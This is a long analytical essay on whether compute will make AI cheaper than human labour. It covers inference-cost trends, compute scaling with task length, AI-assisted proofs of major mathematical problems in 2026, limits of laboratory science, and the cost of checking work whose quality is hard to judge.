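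The results under spending caps are stronger evidence. The critic estimated how long a task could be for a model to have at least an even chance of completing it within a given fraction of the human cost. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost. The cap also limits spending on failed attempts, so with an even chance of success and a cap of 1/32, the average cost per success is at most 1/16 of the human cost, if identifying the successes is free.

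For tasks of up to several hours that a computer can score, the critic has the better argument. Failures that are hard to recognise and tasks that no model has yet completed could still make AI expensive, but METR's data cannot measure either cost.

### Larger tasks and more compute per unit of work

Companies can spend more on inference because they give AI larger tasks, or because AI uses more compute for the same amount of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that only the second brings AI closer to costing as much as a person. If AI completes a one-hour task for $4 and a ten-hour task for $40, its cost has risen tenfold, but so has the cost of hiring someone. If the ten-hour task instead costs $400, AI has become ten times more expensive relative to a person, and such increases have to stop once the two cost the same.

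Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar cost ratio. It considers gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. The graphs in its article illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. Ord commented on the article that small budgets work even better than it suggested, with some horizons growing as roughly the fifth power of compute before returns diminish. But newer models trained with more practice were not always cheaper than older ones at a given horizon.

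The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how compute grows with task length. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from 2026, takes 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks and finds the fewest tokens with which any agent completed each one. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If b is 1, the number of tokens per hour of human work stays constant. If b is 0.7, a task ten times longer needs only about five times as many tokens. In either case, the cost ratio should not rise with task length, which agrees with the critic's result. However, AISI also used only successful runs, and only the cheapest of those.

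The article's rounded examples suggest something less reassuring. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. A rise from a million tokens to a billion is a thousandfold increase for about 40 times as much work, much steeper than the fitted power law. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the difference decides whether AI is worth using for a week-long task that would cost $4,800 at Ord's rate for a software engineer:

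| Growth from one million tokens for one hour | Tokens for 40 hours | Inference cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with b = 0.7 | 13 million | $66 | 1% |
| Power law with b = 1.0 | 40 million | $200 | 4% |
| AISI's rounded examples | 1 billion | $5,000 | 104% |

Two cases fall between these extremes. AISI's simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, close to the power law with b at 1. But in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. If the work would have taken three 40-hour weeks, that is up to about 8 million tokens per hour. The number of tokens needed per hour of human work may therefore rise somewhat for the longest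 tasks, but there are too few such tasks to estimate by how much.

### Where extra inference compute helps

AI companies can also use inference compute to get more from an existing model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On five benchmarks, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's context window filled up, it wrote a summary and continued. It could also submit many answers, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

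| Benchmark | Token budget, usual to largest tested | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
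| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains in software are not surprising, since the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a 600-fold increase in inference compute hardly improved the answers, so more compute did not make up for whatever the models lacked. The FrontierMath results are more encouraging, but the test had only 12 problems and gains varied widely between models.

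Feedback explains part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later switched to a wrong answer. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a patient would need some way to tell which to trust.

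A company can spend the same budget on one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget across ten attempts, with one correct answer counting as success, raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt only with very large budgets, because each attempt needed enough compute to make progress. Parallel attempts are therefore a poor substitute for sustained work on long projects.

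Newer models can make more use of a large token budget. An earlier AISI study found that extra compute rarely helped with cyberattacks until late 2025, after which models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. *More compute, more capability* found that raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the best 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. As in Ord's calculation, though, the budget is a maximum, so the average number of tokens used per task may have risen much less.

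Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that overall success rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. If ten times the budget adds 12 percentage points, gaining 24 points takes a hundred times the budget. These diminishing returns apply to the whole set of tasks. Each individual task needs a fairly narrow range of tokens, and a larger budget mostly brings harder tasks within reach. Easier tasks still use few tokens, so the compute used across the economy need not grow as fast as the token budget per task.

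People may still be the better investment when a project needs continual improvement. METR (2026) had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experienced contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make training 1 percent faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. Agents found some improvements cheaply, then found few others. After agents had spent more than $10,000, METR estimated that the budget above which people became the better investment was at most $3,000.

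Experiments on other chips, rather than running the models, made up about 70 to 90 percent of spending in most runs, and METR thought its agents used those chips inefficiently. Experiments could also be the main cost in other research, where an AI scientist might be cheap to run but still need an expensive laboratory.

Companies' large compute bills do not settle the question either, because they show total spending rather than the cost of each task. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that compute for his team cost far more than its employees. If each employee runs many agents and gets far more done, compute can cost more than salaries even though AI is cheaper for every task.

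### How quickly the cost falls

A task that is too expensive when AI can first do it may soon become affordable. Using benchmark results and token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a threefold annual reduction to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

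Over the same period, running the leading models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold because users pay less for what AI could already do and more for the newest abilities, which often come from larger models and longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's analysis makes high inference costs look more permanent than they are, because it considers only models that were the best when they came out. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of fivefold per year.

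We can use these rates to estimate how long a high cost would delay automation:

years until AI is as cheap as a person = log(initial cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

A task that AI could at first do only at 100 times the human cost would become competitive after about 2.9 years if AI's costs fell fivefold a year, and after two years if they fell tenfold. Even starting at 10,000 times the human cost would delay automation by only four to six years.

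Costs may not keep falling this fast for the hardest work. Developers make AI cheaper partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI notes that such models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that a model below a certain size may never have strong general abilities. Estimates of how fast costs fall also vary greatly. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates a typical fall of 73-fold a year for a different set of tests, but other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold.

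### Trading training compute for inference compute

Ruiloba Portilla used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to see how much extra inference makes up for a smaller training run. The best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent, while those trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Models trained with a tenth of the compute thus needed about 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2.

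At that rate, extra inference could close only part of Davidson's gap. If AI now costs 3 percent as much as a person, it can use about 33 times as much inference before it loses its cost advantage. That would replace about 1.3 orders of magnitude of training compute. Replacing all four orders of magnitude would take about 43,000 times as many tokens, making the AI about 1,300 times as expensive as a person. Tokens from smaller models cost less, which loosens the limit slightly, but returns to extra inference diminish and scores eventually stop rising.

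Ord's estimates, which Epoch AI discusses, suggest a more favorable trade-off between inference and one kind of training, reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more inference compute raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. Achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would have taken 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI cautions that the charts had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. The 10,000-fold figure also covers only reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of total training compute.

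Using more tokens to make up for a weaker model seems to work worst on the hardest tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, and that its advantage generally appeared on the harder tests. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. On the robot puzzles in *RoboARC* (2026), Kimi 3.1 Pro used about five times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5 and solved only 31 percent. A weaker model may use more compute because it has not found an approach that works.

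Inference costs can also increase the training compute that full automation requires. If AI can do a task but is too expensive to run, developers can train a smaller model on much more data, which makes each later use cheaper. They already do this, and according to Ruiloba Portilla, models have been shrinking by about 40 percent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. For work that millions of people do every day, such as bookkeeping, developers can save money overall by spending far more on training than the first successful model needed.

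When a task has to succeed only once, such as designing a new drug or proving a theorem, it can be worth running an existing model on it for a long time, because everyone can use the result without paying to find it again. If the model occasionally succeeds and a computer can check its answers, a large inference budget can replace a larger training run and make the task possible years earlier. Without a reliable check, a company may pay for a thousand attempts and still not know which one to use.

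## Novel discovery in mathematics and science

Between May and November 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results are some evidence against the claim that AI will automate original research last, which is plausible because developers cannot train a model on ideas that nobody has had yet. Mathematics is a good place to test the claim because it has a reliable check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks a formal proof step by step and rejects it if any step is invalid, so it can pick out one valid proof from a thousand attempts with very little compute.

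### From small improvements to whole proofs

The first systems to find new mathematics worked by trial and error. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, had a language model write short programs, kept those that scored best and had the model produce variations on them. It found larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than any previously known. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve used a similar loop on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

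Other systems learned to write proofs. AlphaProof, working with a separate program for geometry, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. The people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers, though the problems are new to the contestants.

### A counterexample to a conjecture from 1946

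In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does a little better:

pairs = n^(1 + C/log log n)

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

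Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. The tools already existed in number theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had invented nothing "fundamentally new" but had worked like an outstanding mathematician.

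OpenAI gave a general-purpose reasoning model a collection of Erdős problems with very little guidance, and it produced this proof in one go. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the argument and wrote a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later translation of the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, which takes two older theorems as given. The result does not seem to have needed an exceptional model either. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a team of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, arrived at the same central construction in 15 rounds of exploration. But the people who ran that system already knew that the conjecture was false.

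Mathematicians missed the counterexample partly because few of them looked for one. Thomas Bloom points out that finding it required someone who knew a specialised branch of number theory and would spend serious time trying to disprove a statement that Erdős firmly believed. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to look for one a month earlier. On this view, the problem had lacked attention, which AI can easily supply.

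Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose that an expert could reconstruct the proof in time t after receiving a hint k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible one, so:

difficulty ≈ 2^k + t

"Look for a counterexample" would normally be a one-bit hint, but it carried more information here because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Each additional bit doubles the search, so if AI could only guess blindly, Davidson's whole factor of 10,000 would cover about 13 more bits, and proofs that depend on several surprising ideas would form a very long tail. Gowers suspected that the unit distance proof needed only a short hint, and was relieved that the model had found a counterexample instead of a proof. But he also expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

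### A hundred agent-years on fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers rely on them, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The proof resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

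OpenAI's staff steered this effort much more than the one on unit distances. They began on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, which hinted that solutions might be within reach. They asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. By running both searches, they in effect used compute to get Gowers' first bit, which is whether the statement is true.

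Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and found a blowup. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Human mathematicians had opened up this approach. Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with realising that the outside force, which most experts ignored, might be enough to make the equations break down.

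The agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started. The group that solved the problem had roughly 10,000 members, so:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 agent-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 100 agent-years

This is a rough upper estimate, because OpenAI added agents along the way and the calculation assumes that they never stop. The total would be 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, since many agents explore dead ends or repeat one another's work. Still, the agents can do more searching in four days than a mathematician does in a whole career.

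The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

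That is a lot of money for one theorem but very little compute compared with training a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that an older model uses 200 billion FLOP per token, and at that rate 130 billion tokens take 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. A recent frontier training run takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much. The internal model probably needed more compute per token, and the agents also had to read each other's messages. Even if these raised the total a hundredfold, it would be under 3 percent of the compute for such a training run.

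GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it may not show that the written proof is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen find that the two proofs do not correspond.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how much the true count can differ from that estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming it was true.

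In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the solutions of a certain equation, called zeros, all lie on one line. The attempt did raise the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. In October, AI proved a weaker statement, which sets a looser limit on the error in estimates of the number of primes. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he made with Claude of the full hypothesis and a more general version.

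Alpöge gave Claude far more guidance, over months of repeated exchanges, than anyone had given OpenAI's model on unit distances. By Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In Gowers' terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hint, and nobody knows how many bits that part contained. There also seems to be no public figure for how much compute the search used.

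The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could have refereed it, yet the checking took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what this involved:

1. The proof uses the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted that statement.
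2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked it as the least digested of three AI-assisted results that appeared that day. The most digested was a readable proof that the Euler equations blow up with no outside force. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

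### What the computing bought

AI helped solve several other problems in the same period. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when systems of polynomial formulas can be reversed, in three or more dimensions. Tao commented that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to have been found by brute force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's own refutation with no human input. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4, not 2 as many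 researchers had expected.

Novelty alone, then, does not make a task one of the last to be automated. The unit distance proof could perhaps count as an unusual combination of known ideas, but that explanation is harder to sustain for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's first impression was that this proof uses the full power of modern work in two deep areas of number theory and geometry.

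The best models still often fail at problems whose answers a machine can check, though there is some evidence that enough inference compute will solve almost all of them. OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes blowup by running thousands of agents at once. But a Google DeepMind team's most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. If each attempt cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. In August, OpenAI published ten results that each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

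Spending on a single problem thus ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $6.5 million, roughly four orders of magnitude. This looks like a long tail within mathematics, but it was short enough for one company to reach a Millennium problem in four days. Training better models beforehand probably accounted for most of the progress, and OpenAI began its effort because its newest model had improved so sharply. Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it within about three months. Progress on a hard task can look this sudden from outside even when general capability rises steadily.

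Mathematics also has nearly all the features that Davidson lists as making a task suitable for AI, including quick feedback and answers that are easier to check than to find. Its rapid automation is therefore weak evidence about how much compute would be needed for research that lacks these advantages.

### When the answer has to come from a laboratory

Experimental science lacks several of them. To find out whether a compound exists, a chemist or a machine has to mix the ingredients and heat them, because checking the logic of the recipe isn't enough. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) built a laboratory in California, the A-Lab, to do this automatically. Software chose recipes using earlier publications, robots prepared and heated the powders, and a model interpreted the X-ray patterns of the results. They reported that in 17 days the system made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described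 as new.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the cases, it had probably made a known, disordered version of the compound it was aiming for. The robots worked quickly, but the check on their results was unreliable, so more attempts would have produced more doubtful discoveries. A misread X-ray pattern can pass for a success until a specialist re-examines it, unlike a false proof in Lean, which the software rejects immediately.

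Biology adds noise and delay. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, this is encouraging rather than conclusive. The number of patients that a trial needs depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between people:

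patients needed ∝ (variation ÷ effect)²

A trial looking for an effect half as large needs four times as many patients, however well AI designed the molecule. Twelve weeks is 2,016 hours, 23 times as long as OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes, and adding agents would not make the patients' lungs respond sooner.

A simple sum shows how this limits the gain from compute:

project time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + laboratory time

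If a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight of experiments, making the thinking instantaneous would still leave eight years of work. If AI instead halved the number of experiments by choosing them better, the project would take six years, even with no change in thinking time. Extra compute is therefore most useful to an experimental science when it replaces experiments or makes each one more informative. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did this very successfully, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century determining. In fields without such data, a larger training run would not make up for the lack of it.

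### Problems that people chose

Even in mathematics, people chose the problems. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute put a prize on Navier–Stokes, and Riemann's question had been famous for over a century. Bloom had to work out what some of Erdős's vaguer problems meant before anyone could give them to a model. Deciding which questions are worth asking, and developing new concepts for asking them, may be a different skill from answering them.

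De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take this objection further in *After Math*, denying that AI has fully solved even the problems it was given. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and build on. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormous proof without first grasping the ideas behind it. A Lean file can now provide a logical proof without an intelligible one. They also argue that much of mathematics consists of forming concepts, unifying distant areas and teaching.

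Tao (2026) raised a related concern before OpenAI's announcement, warning that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use, since weather forecasters already know what the equations can and cannot do. Mathematicians wanted the methods they expected to invent while looking for it.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the companion paper on unit distances, Bloom notes that the counterexample brought none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. But four mathematicians, including Bloom, built on it, using related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture of Erdős's. In the same paper, Daniel Litt observed that many mathematicians spend long periods building theories instead of working on separate problems, and that AI had so far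 had minimal impact on Litt's own area, arithmetic geometry. Six months later, the Riemann proof appeared to draw heavily on that area. This suggests that AI can now use deep theories, but it does not show that AI can invent one that mathematicians would want.

There are also small signs of AI choosing its own questions. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it made progress on a related problem instead. A proof of 17 million lines must also contain many intermediate statements that nobody asked for. But in both cases a person set the final goal, and that goal determined which side questions were useful. A proper test would be to let a system choose a research direction without being given a goal, then see whether other researchers took it up. That could take years, and no proof assistant can score how interesting a question is. AI lacks good feedback on its choice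 of questions, as do people who have to judge which research is promising.

Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too. If he is wrong, people would keep a valuable part of mathematics, but research could still become much faster. If choosing problems and forming concepts made up a tenth of a mathematician's work and AI did the rest, research would speed up by a factor of 10 to 1,000 under Davidson's formula. Mathematicians might then have far more proofs than they could read, and Yates suggests that producing proofs may no longer be much of a bottleneck.

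## Tacit judgment and work whose quality is hard to check

Mathematicians can often tell an interesting question from a dull one but cannot write down rules for doing so. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of this kind of skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how. Tacit judgment is the same ability used to assess things, as when an editor decides that a paragraph doesn't work or a builder decides that an old wall will hold.

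The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs had resisted computers. A programmer has to spell out every step, so computers took over work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and left work that depends on tacit knowledge. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor put management in this second group because it calls for intuition, and cleaning because it calls for constant adjustment to one's surroundings. Machine learning was a possible way to automate this work too. Some researchers expected it to match human skill given enough computing power and data, while others thought it would get things right on average but miss the important exceptions.

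### Examples in place of rules

Machine learning weakened Autor's barrier because nobody has to state the rule any more. Given enough labelled photographs of faces, training adjusts a network until it labels them correctly, even though the network's rule is as hard to put into words as a person's. Image generators likewise learned what makes a photograph look real, though nobody had written it down. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that US adults recognise images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

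Medical diagnosis also relies on tacit judgment, because experienced doctors often recognise a disease before they can explain how. A model can learn from past cases in which the correct diagnosis is known, and developers can use such cases to measure whether a change to the model improved it.

Such cases are not always available. Doctors in ordinary practice may never find out whether they were right, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere.

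The modern, narrower version of Autor's claim is therefore that AI lags at work where no quick, reliable signal shows whether the result is good. Such work need not be tacit. A pension fund might follow an investment rule that fits on one page, and nobody will know for thirty years whether the rule was good. Some tacit work is also easy to check, such as judging whether a melon is ripe, because anyone can cut the melon open.

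### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this claim into equations. They give every task two separate costs:

cost to automate = complexity ÷ (compute × knowledge)

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

A task's complexity is roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to do it well. Knowledge includes what is public and what a firm has recorded privately. AI can take over a task once automating it costs less than the wage of the person doing it. People can rely on the result only if checking it costs no more than they would pay for that assurance.

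Suppose the cost of checking a task is an expert's hourly wage times the hours until the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. For an expert who earns $100 an hour and has 10 units of experience, checking a program whose tests take six minutes costs $1. Checking a hiring decision whose quality becomes clear only after a working year of 2,000 hours costs $20,000. A 10,000-fold increase in compute, the full size of Davidson's gap, would make both tasks 10,000 times cheaper to automate but would not change either checking cost.

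The two costs divide work into four zones. The names come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are illustrations:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone (short programs) | Runaway Risk Zone (long-range business plans) |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone (plumbing repairs) | Pure Tacit Zone (bringing up a child) |

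More compute moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but never from the right column to the left. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI for work that is too expensive to check, rather than leave it to people, because each firm gains from the cheap output while others bear part of the harm if it is bad. This work could be automated early and done badly for years before anyone noticed.

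Checking may also become more expensive as AI spreads. People gain experience partly by doing routine work, which AI takes over first, so there may be fewer experts later. Even if experts check faster, checking may not get cheaper, because their pay could rise faster than their speed.

However, the conclusion that compute cannot make checking cheaper is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check a computer can do, such as a software test, as part of the work AI does rather than as checking. A better automatic test would help a firm just as much under either label. Their formula also counts the whole delay as a cost, although the expert can do other work in the meantime. They justify this by saying that the expert is responsible for any undetected error until the outcome is known. An insurer that pooled thousands of such risks could probably bear them for much less.

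The equations mostly concern whether a customer can accept finished work, but a developer also needs some signal of quality earlier, to train the model. The automation formula multiplies compute by knowledge, so doubling the compute makes up for halving the knowledge. This is optimistic for work where the missing knowledge is knowledge of what counts as a good result.

### Judging research proposals

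*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of AI on work that can't be checked quickly. Experts and models judged AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident in the comparison and the scores differed by at least two points.

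Claude Fable 5, the best model, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60 percent of proposal pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would do so 77 percent of the time. For this estimate, they drew scores from the researchers in the opposite discussion pair, who had often each read only one of the two proposals. In the 50 proposal pairs where one of those researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

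Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, scoring near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General progress had apparently done little for their judgment of research. But the test had only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Fable 5 may have been guessing, and the test could easily miss a moderate difference between two models.

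Fable 5's errors were also uneven. It scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Correcting such a bias might be fairly easy and would not require a larger training run.

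The experts' judgments were unreliable before discussion, when their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent among strongly confident judgments, and to 77 percent when only pairs with wide differences in score were kept. The human score therefore comes from pairs chosen partly because people agreed about them. A comment on the *TASTE* forum post adds that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web, so neither side could give a considered opinion. Because nobody carried out the proposed research, the test measures whether AI agrees with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

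### Office work and the "growing chasm"

Epoch AI's trials on its own office work cover a wider range of judgment. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart. The two best models earned about two-thirds of the marks, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A manager who receives work that is two-thirds right still has to find the errors.

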